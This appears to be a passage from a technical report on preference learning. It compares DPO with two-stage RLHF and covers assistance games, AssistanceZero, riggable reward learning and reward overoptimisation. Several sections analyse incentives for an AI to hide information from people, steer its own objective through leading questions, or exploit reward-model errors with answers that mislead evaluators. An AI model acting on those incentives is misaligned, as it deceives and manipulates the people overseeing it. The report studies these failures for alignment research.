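The equivalence theorem assumes that the reward model and the policy are equally expressive. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) analyses what happens when they are not. It assumes unlimited comparisons and perfect training, and measures success by the intended reward minus the KL penalty. A model class is misspecified if no setting of its parameters can represent what it is meant to learn.

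| | Reward model can represent the intended reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the optimum** | Tie | DPO is at least as good |
| **Policy cannot** | Two-stage RLHF is at least as good | Either can win |

A small example, with numbers chosen for this report, illustrates both unequal cases. Answers A and B are worth 2, and answer C is worth 0. The reference policy produces each answer a third of the time, and β is 0.2. The policy being trained has one adjustable parameter, θ, and produces A, B and C with probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. It can't make both A and B more likely, because raising the probability of one lowers the probability of the other.

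Two-stage RLHF with an accurate reward model finds the best compromise between reward and penalty. Its policy writes A more than 99.9% of the time, with an average reward of 2.00 and a penalty of 0.22. DPO picks the θ that best predicts people's choices. Raising θ makes choices of A over C more likely but choices of B over C less likely, and the two effects balance exactly at θ = 0. DPO therefore leaves the policy where it started, writing the worthless answer a third of the time and giving an average reward of 1.33. Collecting fresh human labels on the policy's outputs doesn't necessarily close this kind of gap in reward.

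If the restriction applies to the reward model instead, it can only score A, B and C as φ, −φ and 0. The best fit is φ = 0, which scores all three answers equally. Policy optimisation then has no difference in reward to learn from, so the policy still gives each answer a probability of one third. DPO with an unrestricted policy learns to write A and B half the time each and almost never C.

A weak policy also makes DPO sensitive to how often people compared each pair. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) describes DPO as minimising the mismatch between the true choice probabilities and those the policy implies, with each pair weighted by how often it occurs in the data. In the example with the restricted policy, suppose the data contain three comparisons of A with C for every comparison of any other pair. DPO's solution then changes from a third each to 86% A, 2%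 B and 12% C, although nobody's preferences have changed. Given enough comparisons, a reward model that can represent the true rewards would learn the same values from either dataset.

When both models are too weak, the two methods perform equally well if the models are limited in exactly the same way. Otherwise, the outcome depends on which method learns the better reward, explicit or implicit. Shi and colleagues show that the models' relative strength doesn't determine this. Even when one model class can represent everything the other can and more, it can win or lose depending on the task. Both methods choose the function that best predicts people's choices, which isn't always the one that leads to the best policy.

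It isn't obvious which case applies to real systems. Shi and colleagues argue that policies are more prone to misspecification than reward models of the same size, because a policy's token probabilities have to account for everything that may follow, as in the "thanks" example. But InstructGPT's largest policy had 175 billion parameters and its reward model only 6 billion, which might suggest a weak reward model.

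### How many comparisons each method needs

Even when both models are strong enough, limited data can make DPO less accurate than a reward model. Shi and colleagues analyse a task in which an answer has two tokens and the reward for the first depends on only k of d features. With n comparisons, a reward model's average squared error in predicting reward differences can shrink in proportion to k log d / n. DPO's error shrinks only in proportion to d / n, because its score for the first token must include the value of what is likely to follow, which can depend on all d features.

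Liu, Shi and Sun list 4,096 features for the internal representation of a text in Mistral 7B, a typical small language model. If 10 of them matter, k log d is 83, where k is the number of features that matter and d is the total. With 50,000 comparisons, and ignoring constant factors, the error is then about 0.0017 for reward learning and 0.082 for DPO, so DPO would need about 49 times as much data for the same accuracy.

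Assuming ten features may be too optimistic. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which good reward models relied on 4.2% to 7.5% of the available features. With 4,096 features, that is 172 to 307, and DPO would need only 1.6 to 2.9 times as much data.

The theorem also assumes that the second token's part of the reward is already known. The faster rate requires an estimator that limits the number of features it uses, which could mean searching through an enormous number of combinations. For a computationally efficient method, the guaranteed error is √(k log d / n). With 10 relevant features and 50,000 comparisons, this is 0.041, half of DPO's error, but beyond about 200,000 comparisons the guarantee is weaker than DPO's. The proof that DPO can't beat d / n applies only when n is on the order of d² or more, which here means about 17 million comparisons. The theorem therefore supports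 the idea that rewards can be easier to learn, but gives little indication of how large the advantage is in practice.

### Small experiments with GPT-2

Shi and colleagues tested both parts of their theory on GPT-2-large (774 million parameters), using questions about safety. They treated an existing harmlessness reward model as the intended reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. In the DPO runs, they used fresh answers from the policy, labelled according to the intended reward.

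The results fitted the theory. Two-stage RLHF did better when only the policy was weak, and DPO did better when only the reward model was weak. DPO also did better when both were weak, which the researchers attribute to their reward model being weaker than their policy. However, the strong reward model was the intended reward itself, which no developer has.

One experiment tested the effect of limited data by training a reward model and a DPO policy on the same 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons. The reward model's advantage in accuracy appeared as the number of comparisons fell. This held whether the labels recorded which answer was better or which was safer. The experiment measured how well each method learned the reward, not how good the resulting policies were.

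Shi and colleagues also use their four cases to explain the results of earlier, larger studies. They cite Ivison and colleagues' (2024) finding, from Tülu 2 models, that PPO can beat DPO when PPO has a good reward model. Shi and colleagues attribute DPO's success in the original sentiment experiment to a weak reward model. This can't be the whole explanation, since DPO also beat the version of PPO that received the true reward.

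### Comparisons on newer models

No method wins consistently in recent experiments. He, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Ultra-DPO*, trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on two datasets, HH-RLHF, which contains the human comparisons that Bai and colleagues collected, and UltraFeedback, which contains AI-generated ones. The table gives win rates against the model before preference training, as judged by GPT-5.2.

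| Method | Type | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Direct | 84.3% | 69.1% |
| IPO | Direct | 84.5% | 72.8% |
| SimPO | Direct | 83.0% | 71.9% |
| PPO | Two-stage | 80.9% | 72.5% |
| RLOO | Two-stage | 84.6% | 69.2% |
| GRPO | Two-stage | 81.6% | 74.2% |
| DAPO | Two-stage | 82.8% | 69.6% |

IPO and SimPO are variants of DPO, while RLOO, GRPO and DAPO are alternatives to PPO. The choice of algorithm within each type matters about as much as the choice between types. RLOO is the best two-stage method on one dataset and the worst on the other.

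The two types behave differently as training moves the policy away from the reference policy. In a separate test on HH-RLHF, He and colleagues found that DPO had a higher win rate than GRPO at small KL divergences. As the divergence grew, GRPO's win rate kept rising over the range they tested, while DPO's peaked and then fell, even though DPO's implicit reward kept getting better at predicting people's choices on held-out comparisons. DPO's loss depends only on how the network ranks answers in the dataset, and the policy increasingly wrote other kinds of answers.

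Two-stage training has its own weakness at large divergences. When He and colleagues weakened the penalty enough, policies trained with a reward model agreed with people's choices on fewer than half of held-out comparisons. Part of the policies' apparent progress therefore came from exploiting the reward model's errors.

In *Ultra-DPO*, He and colleagues propose a method of the same name that adds a second term to DPO's loss. During training, the policy writes new answers, its own implicit reward scores them, and the update makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The method uses no separate reward model or new human labels, yet it reached 87.8% on HH-RLHF and 78.4% on UltraFeedback, better than every method in the table. Trained on half of the HH-RLHF comparisons, it beat every other method trained on all of them. When the KL penalty on the second term was close to zero, the policy moved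 rapidly away from the reference policy and its win rate dropped.

Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that two-stage training helps because a separate reward model learns a simpler function. If that were the only reason, a policy should gain little from its own implicit reward. The gain of 3.5 points over DPO on HH-RLHF suggests that training on fresh answers is useful in itself, even though the scores contain no new information about what people want. Swamy and colleagues had already found that choosing among a DPO policy's answers with DPO's own implicit reward raised the win rate, though choosing with a separate reward model raised it more.

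Other work supports the claim that a separate model predicts preferences better. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) found that a separately trained preference model predicted probabilities closer to the true ones than DPO's implicit reward did, and was more accurate on newly generated answers. He and colleagues acknowledge that implicit rewards may rely on superficial features of the wording, which would make them less reliable when the same content is reworded.

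The model that training starts from can matter more than the training method. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) trained Qwen and Gemma models on HH-RLHF, using either DPO or an objective based directly on a reward. Each run started either from the developer's finished chat model or from a model that had only learned to imitate good answers. The table gives win rates against the finished chat model.

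| Starting point | Method | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished chat model | DPO | 46.9% | 47.1% |
| Finished chat model | Direct reward | 72.4% | 68.4% |
| Imitation only | DPO | 82.0% | 54.2% |
| Imitation only | Direct reward | 73.8% | 75.9% |

DPO gave the best Qwen result in the table when it started from the imitation model, and the worst when it started from the finished chat model. On Gemma, it did worse than training on a reward, whichever model it started from. The percentages exclude ties, which were common and made up more than half of the comparisons for Gemma's finished chat model. The methods were also never compared directly with each other. Even so, a researcher who tested only Qwen from the imitation model would have recommended DPO, while one who tested any of the other three combinations alone would have recommended training on a reward.

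## Agents that learn the reward while acting

DPO removes the separate reward model, but the policy still stops learning what people want before it starts working for them. In an assistance game, a single policy learns what the person wants while acting on what it has learned. The person is part of the agent's environment, and what they want is a hidden fact about that environment.

### The game

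Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the game for a human and a robot. It has these parts:

- a set of states, and a set of actions for each player
- a rule that gives the probability of the next state, given the current state and both actions
- a set Θ of possible reward parameters, and a reward r(s, a_H, a_R; θ) that depends on the state, both actions and the parameter θ
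- a starting distribution over states and parameters, which both players know, and a discount γ.

Chance picks θ once, before play begins, and only the human sees it. At each step both players act, see each other's action and receive the same reward. The best pair of policies maximises the average of Σ γᵗ r(s, a_H, a_R; θ). The robot starts with a belief b(θ) and updates it after each human action:

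b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) · π_H(a_H | s, θ),

where π_H is the human's policy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot can act optimally if it remembers only this belief and the current state.

In two-stage RLHF, the policy maximises one function, r̂. If the comparisons don't show whether people want A or B, r̂ still assigns each a reward, and the policy can't score higher by finding out which reward is wrong. The robot in the game, however, earns reward according to the actual θ, so it gains from any information that improves its later actions.

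The human gains from teaching, too. In an example from the same paper, a paperclip is worth θ, a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the robot's prior over θ is uniform from 0 to 1. The human makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so a human working alone would make two staples. A robot that expects this would infer that θ is below 0.5 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human's items are then worth 0.02 less, but the robot's are worth 4.1 more. In the best pair of policies, the human makes one of each whenever θ is between 0.446 and 0.554.

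This version of the game has a learning phase and then a phase in which the robot works alone, much like two-stage RLHF. In the second phase, the robot can do no better than maximise the average of the rewards that are still possible given the evidence. Once no more evidence can arrive, a fixed reward works just as well, provided it equals that average. The case for a single policy that both learns the reward and acts on it depends on what the agent could still learn while it works.

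### Asking, waiting and watching

In *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, Shah, Freire and colleagues (2020) argue that an agent which learns the reward in one stage and acts in another can't take into account how its actions affect what it learns. In their main example, a robot has to bake a pie for someone without knowing which filling she wants, and she is out and can't answer questions.

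Suppose, using invented numbers, that apple, blueberry and cherry are equally likely. The right pie is worth 10, a wrong one is worth 0, and each hour until the pie is ready subtracts 1. She will be back in an hour. The crust takes an hour, and filling and baking take another.

| Plan | Ready after | Chance of the right filling | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a filling and bake | 2 hours | 33% | 1.3 |
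| Wait, ask, then start | 3 hours | 100% | 7 |
| Make the crust, ask, then fill it | 2 hours | 100% | 8 |

An agent that optimises its current average reward values each of the three pies at 3.3, so it has no reason to stop after making the crust. An agent that finishes learning the reward before acting gets 7. To get 8, an agent has to plan for an answer it doesn't have yet and first do the work that every answer would require, which is making the crust. A developer could program the agent to pause after the crust, but in an assistance game pausing there is part of the best policy.

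The same reasoning determines which questions are worth asking. The value of a question is

E[max_a E(r | a, answer)] − max_a E(r | a),

the average reward of the best action after hearing the answer, minus that of the best action without it. If no answer would change the action, the value is zero.

Shah and colleagues point out that the robot needs to know how to dispose of food only if the ingredients have gone bad. Suppose the food is bad 10% of the time, the robot has no idea which of two bins the human prefers, using the wrong bin reduces the reward by 2, and asking a question reduces it by 0.5. Knowing the answer raises the expected reward by 1 if the food is bad, but by only 0.1 if the robot asks before looking. Under the best policy, the robot therefore asks only after finding bad food. A reward learner that asks about whatever it is most uncertain of might start with the bins, because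 it is maximally uncertain about them.

The robot can also learn without asking. If she comes home and starts helping, her choice of fruit is evidence of which pie she wants. Suppose she reaches for the cherries 80% of the time when she wants cherry pie and 10% of the time otherwise. If the robot sees her reach for them, the probability that she wants cherry pie rises from 33% to 80%. A standard reward model, by contrast, learns only from the comparisons that developers collected.

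A robot can infer what people want even from a room that nobody is in. On the podcast TalkRL, Rohin Shah describes a robot that finds fragile vases unbroken on a table and infers that somebody wants them left alone. In *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, Shah warns against simply optimising a reward inferred this way, because that reward will strongly favour leaving everything as it is. He prefers to use the inference as the robot's starting belief in an assistance game, where later evidence can revise it.

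### How hard the game is to solve

Games in which two cooperating players each have private information are extremely hard in general. Assistance games are easier because the only private information is θ, which only the human knows. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduce the game to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a planning problem with one decision-maker who can't see the whole state. Here the decision-maker is an imaginary coordinator who tells the robot what to do and gives the human an action for every possible θ. With 3 human actions and 20 possible values of θ, the coordinator has 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible sets of instructions for the human at every step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) avoids this exponential growth by using the fact that the human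 knows everything relevant. If the human's policy is fixed and known, only the robot's policy has to be found, but finding it still means solving a POMDP.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient algorithms with guarantees for repeated assistance games. In each of T rounds, the human has a preference θ, which may change between rounds, and takes an action. The assistant sees the action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. The players have to develop conventions about what each human action means. With 10 preferences and 5 actions for each player, there are about 30 billion pairs of policies.

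Their measure of failure is

α · (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies) − (total reward actually earned),

which they call α-approximate assistance regret. For α = 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, their algorithms keep this regret to roughly T^(3/4). The average shortfall per round therefore shrinks towards zero, and halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the players agree beforehand on a code in which the human can spell out new conventions, the regret grows only as √T, and halving the shortfall takes 4 times as many rounds.

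The 63% comes from diminishing returns. A new convention helps less when the human already has many others to choose from, and there are good approximation algorithms for problems with this property. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage unless RP = NP, which most complexity theorists consider very unlikely. If the best pair of policies earns 0.8 per round, the guarantee is only about 0.51, although the result may be much better in particular games.

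These guarantees don't solve the problem RLHF was designed for. The assistant observes the reward at the end of every round, whereas nobody can observe the intended reward of a chatbot's answer. The human also has to follow an algorithm, which works out good conventions from past preferences and changes them rarely enough for the assistant to keep up. And the preferences can't depend on what happened in earlier rounds.

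*Achieving Alignment Through Adaptive Play* (Isa, Burden and Ratliff, 2026) studies a helper that sees the other agent's actions but not the reward. Repeated interaction provably leads both agents to optimal policies without the helper ever working out the objective. The proof requires a smooth objective with no flat spots where neither agent sees a way to improve even though a better solution exists elsewhere.

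### AssistanceZero

For years, researchers solved assistance games only in tiny worlds with about ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person builds a house in a version of Minecraft, and the assistant helps without seeing the plan. The world has 1,100 positions and ten types of block, counting air. Placing or breaking a block correctly earns 1 point, and doing so incorrectly loses 1 point.

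PPO easily learned to build houses when it could see the plan, but it was almost useless as an assistant. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues think PPO failed because it had to learn to predict the goal and to act on its predictions at the same time, from a very noisy reward.

The paper's algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates learning the reward from choosing actions. It extends AlphaZero, which plays Go and chess by searching through possible moves. One network predicts which block belongs at each position and what the person will do next, and a search uses these predictions to choose the assistant's action. The table shows results on new houses with a simulated human, who stopped before finishing most of them.

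| Assistant | House completed | Human's block actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best modified version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The most successful method for a game that combines reward learning and acting still keeps them separate inside the agent. Unlike a reward model in RLHF, its goal predictor gives probabilities instead of a single answer and revises them after every action. When a person broke one block of a wall that was too high, the assistant inferred the right height and removed the other excess blocks.

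The researchers also compared AssistanceZero with an assistant that first learned to predict human builders' actions and then to imitate an expert helper. This corresponds to the training a chatbot receives before RLHF. With a more realistic simulated human, the imitator built 2.9% of the house and AssistanceZero built 26.0%. Real players rated the imitator's helpfulness at 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and an expert human's at 4.0.

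Laidlaw and colleagues did not include an RLHF baseline, explaining that people find it very hard to compare single actions, such as a step to the left. This is a fair reason, but Christiano and colleagues had people compare clips of behaviour for such tasks, and nobody knows how well that would have worked here. The results show that a large assistance game can be solved, but not whether the solution beats two-stage RLHF.

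Training also depended on knowing the goals. The goal predictor learned from the actual plans of the training houses, so the assistant had to infer goals only from people's behaviour, with the reward function given. For chatbots, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest using written task descriptions as the goals, one language model to play the user and another to judge whether the task was completed. The judge's verdict would serve as a proxy for the intended reward, and the policy could exploit the judge's mistakes just as it can exploit a reward model's.

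### When the model of the person is wrong

The agent updates its belief in each θ by multiplying it by π_H(a_H | s, θ), the probability that a person who wants θ would take action a_H in state s. As *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) notes, the update therefore depends on the human's whole policy, including what the person would have done under every other θ. RLHF's model of people, the Bradley-Terry formula, can also be wrong, but it is much simpler than the model an assistance game needs, which must cover everything people do while the agent is working.

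Laidlaw and colleagues tried eight such models. Two were built on the assumption that people play to win, and they predicted real players badly and built houses much too fast. Models trained to imitate 18 recorded sessions predicted single actions well, but their small errors added up. After 20 minutes, the most accurate of these had finished 71% of a house, compared with 95% for real players. Adding a search for good moves raised completion to 91% and made predictions only slightly worse, and the researchers used that model to train their final assistant.

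*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) simulates people who are still discovering what they like by trying different options. Assistants that modelled this learning usually helped, but those that assumed people already knew what they liked, and only occasionally slipped, sometimes did worse than no assistant. Because slightly wrong rewards can be dangerous, *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) trains agents to increase people's influence over what happens next, whatever those people want.

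Even a correct model can lead to behaviour that people would object to. Laidlaw and colleagues say that assistance games remove the incentive to deceive, because the assistant earns the true reward and gains nothing from making a good impression. But *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons et al., 2025) shows that when people choose noisily, as in the Bradley-Terry model, an assistant can have an incentive to interfere with what they see.

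Suppose option A is always better than option B, by 2 points half the time and by 8 points the other half. People who can see the current difference mistakenly choose B 12% of the time when it is 2 points and almost never when it is 8, so they lose 0.12 points on average. People who know only that the difference averages 5 points choose B 0.7% of the time and lose 0.03 points on average. An assistant that shares their reward would therefore hide whether the difference is 2 or 8 points.

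### Steering what is learned

A learner that acts before its objective is settled may be able to influence what that objective will be. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, define this precisely. Let h be the complete history of a run, and let P(R | h) be the probability that the learning process gives to reward function R after that history. An agent that maximises whatever reward it ends up with chooses the policy π with the highest value of

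V(π) = Σ_h P(h | π) Σ_R P(R | h) R(h).

The agent can raise V by doing better on a given reward, or by bringing about a history that leads to an easier one. The learning process is riggable if the average reward function it arrives at,

Σ_h P(h | π) Σ_R P(R | h) R,

depends on the agent's policy.

In their example, a child will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Being a banker is worth 10 to a child who wants to be a banker, and being a doctor is worth 1 to a child who wants to be a doctor. If the mother is sure to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child chooses the goal by choosing whom to ask. The child would still ask the mother if doing so took 1 point off the reward under either goal, although asking the father and becoming a banker anyway would score higher whichever goal is right.

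Armstrong and colleagues trained agents in a small grid world based on this story, with a penalty of 0.1 per step. When both parents would say "doctor", the agent learned not to ask. Without an answer, it gave each career a 50% chance, so going directly to the banker's money had an apparent value of 4.9, while asking first would have earned at most 0.7. Under the correct reward, the agent's choice was worth −0.1.

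A process can pass this test and still be open to manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides which side a chess program plays, and the program earns a reward if that side wins. Before the toss, the program can reverse this rule so that it earns the reward if the other side wins. The average reward function stays the same, because white and black wins each still earn the reward half the time. But the program can now earn the reward by losing on purpose, which is much easier than winning.

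The stronger condition is that the learning process be uninfluenceable. The right reward must then be a fact about the environment μ, and the history only evidence about which environment the agent is in:

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h).

An exact assistance game meets this condition, because θ is drawn at random before play and the robot updates its belief by Bayes' rule. The protection fails if the agent misreads evidence it has influenced. Suppose someone is equally likely to want A or B, and a leading question about whether they want A gets the answer "yes" 90% of the time whatever they want. A correct update leaves the belief that they want A at 50%, because the answer carries no information. If the agent instead takes every answer at face value, asking the question raises that belief to 90% on average, and an agent that knows this can use leading questions to choose which objective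 it learns.

Separating the stages removes the agent's incentive to change its objective while the reward model is fixed. Armstrong and colleagues compare telling an agent to maximise a reward that somebody wrote in an envelope an hour ago with telling it to maximise one that somebody will write there in an hour. Only in the second case can the agent gain by writing the note itself. Two-stage RLHF with comparisons collected beforehand is like the first case, since nothing the policy writes can change r̂. But the policy can still gain from answers that r̂ overrates, including those that would mislead evaluators, such as answers with the hidden installation errors described earlier.

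When developers collect new comparisons of the policy's answers, those answers affect the next reward model. Ordinary policy optimisation does not reward the policy for this effect, because it scores each answer with the current r̂ only. An agent that valued its score in later rounds would have a reason to influence the people judging it. Armstrong and colleagues also propose a version of the envelope that stays safe, in which the agent maximises the reward that people would have written if they had never turned it on. This requires working out what people would have written, and it means they can no longer correct the objective later. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

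## How reward errors become policy errors

When the reward model overrates certain outputs, the harm depends on how often the trained policy produces them. The policy may produce them thousands of times as often as they appear in the comparison data.

### Where regret comes from

Let π* be the policy with the highest average intended reward and π̂ the policy that training produces. The regret is J(π*) − J(π̂), and adding and subtracting the reward model's average scores for both policies gives

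regret = E_π*[r* − r̂] + (E_π*[r̂] − E_π̂[r̂]) + E_π̂[r̂ − r*],

where E_π is the average over the outputs of policy π. The difference in round brackets can't exceed the optimiser's shortfall, which is the gap between π̂'s score and the highest score that any policy could reach. Regret is therefore at most the sum of

- the reward model's underestimate of the best policy's outputs
- the optimiser's shortfall
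- the reward model's overestimate of the trained policy's outputs.

In an earlier three-answer example, the reward model scored A, B and C at 2, 1 and 0, although their intended rewards were 0, 2 and 1. The best policy always writes B, which the reward model underestimates by 1. At β = 1, the trained policy averages 1.38 by the reward model's scoring, 0.62 short of the maximum of 2. Part of this shortfall is deliberate, because of the KL penalty. The reward model also overestimates the trained policy's outputs by 0.41 on average. These three errors add up to an upper limit on regret of about 2, while the actual regret is 1.04. The limit is about 1 point too high because it measures the shortfall from A's score of 2, whereas the best policy scores only 1.

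Developers fit the reward model to outputs that people have compared, but the errors that matter most are on outputs from the best policy and the trained policy. Nobody knows what the best policy would write, and the trained policy's outputs didn't exist when developers fitted the reward model. Training also favours high-scoring outputs, whether they are good or the reward model overestimates them, so the errors that matter most are far from a random sample.

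### An error on one output in 10,000

Suppose an odd output has a probability of 0.0001 under the reference policy, an intended reward of −5 and a learned reward of +5. Both rewards are 0 for every other output. The average error over the reference policy's outputs is only 0.0001 × 10 = 0.001, so the reward model would look excellent in almost any test on those outputs. A set of 1,000 comparisons contains 2,000 outputs and has an 82% chance of not including the odd one.

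At β = 1, the formula for the optimal policy multiplies the odd output's probability by e⁵, or about 148, before rescaling, so the policy produces it about 1.5% of the time. Halving β squares this factor to about 22,000, and the policy produces the odd output about 69% of the time. The average learned reward rises from almost 0 to 0.07 and then 3.4, while the average intended reward falls to −0.07 and then −3.4.

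*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result. The gap between training on the learned reward and training on the intended one grows exponentially with the size of the reward error and with 1/β. In the example, a correct score at β = 1 would have divided the odds of the odd output by 148 instead of multiplying them by 148. The 10-point error therefore changes the odds by a factor of about 22,000 at β = 1 and about 485 million at β = 0.5.

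### Coverage

Coverage describes how well the comparison data represent the outputs of a particular policy. A simple measure is the largest ratio

C(π) = max π(y|x) / μ(y|x),

where μ(y|x) is the probability of output y in the data. No output counts more than C(π) times as much in the policy's average as in the data's average, so

E_π|r̂ − r*| ≤ C(π) · E_μ|r̂ − r*|.

If the reference policy supplied the data in the example, the trained policy at β = 0.5 writes the odd output about 6,900 times as often as it occurs in the data. Multiplying this by the average error of 0.001 gives 6.9, which is exactly how much the reward model overestimates the trained policy's outputs on average. A policy that writes no output more than twice as often as it occurs in the data would have an average error of at most 0.002. If a policy writes an output that could never occur in the data, C(π) is infinite, and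 a small fitting error puts no limit on the average error over that policy's outputs.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, derive a finer version for rewards that are linear in d features of an output. With n comparisons, a cautious method that they propose has a probability of at least 1 − δ of keeping the regret below

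c · √((d + log(1/δ)) / n) · ‖Σ^(−1/2)(φ* − v)‖,

where c is a constant that depends on the range of possible rewards. The square root limits the error in fitting the comparisons, and it shrinks as the data grow. The last factor measures coverage. In it, φ* is the average feature vector of the best policy's outputs, v is a fixed reference point, such as the most common features in the data, and the matrix Σ records how much the compared outputs differed in each feature.

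For example, suppose 99% of the compared pairs differ only by one unit of length, and the other 1% differ only by one unit of accuracy. If the best outputs stand out by one unit of length, the coverage factor is about 1. If they stand out by one unit of accuracy, it is 1/√0.01, or 10, and it takes 100 times as many comparisons to compensate. Zhu and colleagues prove that, apart from the constant, no method can do better in the worst case.

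The usual method, which fits r̂ and then chooses the highest-scoring output, has no such guarantee. Zhu and colleagues construct a task with four possible outputs in which this method's expected regret is at least 0.1, however many comparisons people make. An output that people rarely compare can cause this failure. For example, an output that is 1 point worse than its rival still wins 27% of comparisons. If people compare the two only once and the worse one wins, its best-fitting reward is as high as the model allows, and policy optimisation may choose it no matter how often people compared the others.

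### Overoptimisation

In the odd-output example, there was nothing to gain from training. Now suppose that 20% of the reference policy's outputs are good, worth 1 on both scales, and that the odd output is still there.

| | Reference policy | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.7 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good outputs | 20% | 29% | 40% | 47% | 33% |
| Odd output | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.1% | 7.2% | 49% |
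| Learned reward | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.83 | 2.79 |
| Intended reward | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.11 | −2.13 |
| Intended reward if r̂ were correct | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.65 |

The learned and intended rewards both rise at first because the policy produces more good outputs. When β falls below about 1, the odd output starts to dominate, and the intended reward drops while the learned reward keeps rising, which is called overoptimisation.

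Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure overoptimisation systematically. Measuring the intended reward would have taken too many human labels, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and called it the gold reward model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, always marking the higher-scoring output as preferred. They fitted smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to these labels. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score. For this they used either PPO, mostly without a KL penalty, or best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

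With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gains in gold score followed the curves

best-of-n: d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d),

where a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. In both, a sets the initial gain and b sets how quickly it disappears. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back at zero at four times the peak's KL divergence. The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the peak's divergence. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from data with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted results with up to 60,000.

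Larger proxy reward models had a smaller b, so their gold scores peaked later and higher. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, even large proxies were little better than guessing. Four times as much data improved the gold score substantially, while going through the same data four times made no difference.

Random noise in the reward model can't explain the decline on its own. If the learned reward is the intended reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, then selecting for a higher score always raises the intended reward too, by a share of

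Var(r*) / (Var(r*) + Var(noise)).

When the true reward and the proxy's error have equal variances, half of each apparent gain is real. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in true reward mainly to outputs unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the data, a proxy may learn to reward length and keep rewarding it in answers that are far too long. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics (2026)* describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies.

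The gold-model design leaves out the error that can arise when people's choices don't reflect what they want, because gold labels match the gold reward perfectly. The curves also come from GPT-3 models and a single set of prompts.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, examine how the amount of data limits the possible gain, which the 2022 experiments had not described with a clear formula. They prove that, with M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the gain in intended reward can't exceed

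σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of the intended reward and p is the chance that a given output is relevant to a given prompt. With p = 1, 600 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.8 standard deviations, and 300,000 allow 5.2. The useful KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of the data, so each doubling of the comparisons justifies increasing it by log 2, or 0.69. The theory assumes that every output has an independent reward, which means that a comparison reveals nothing about outputs that people didn't compare. Real reward models do generalise to such outputs, and p only roughly allows for this.

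The formula still fitted the experiments well. A 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled up to 300,000 comparisons for proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and the researchers recorded the highest gold score that each proxy could reach. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, while one based on √M explained 80.3%. A curve based on log M explained 99.0%, so the experiment shows that returns diminish sharply but gives little evidence for √(log M) over log M. The tests only selected or reweighted existing outputs, and Aouad and colleagues leave policy training and human preferences for future work.

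### Overoptimisation without a reward model

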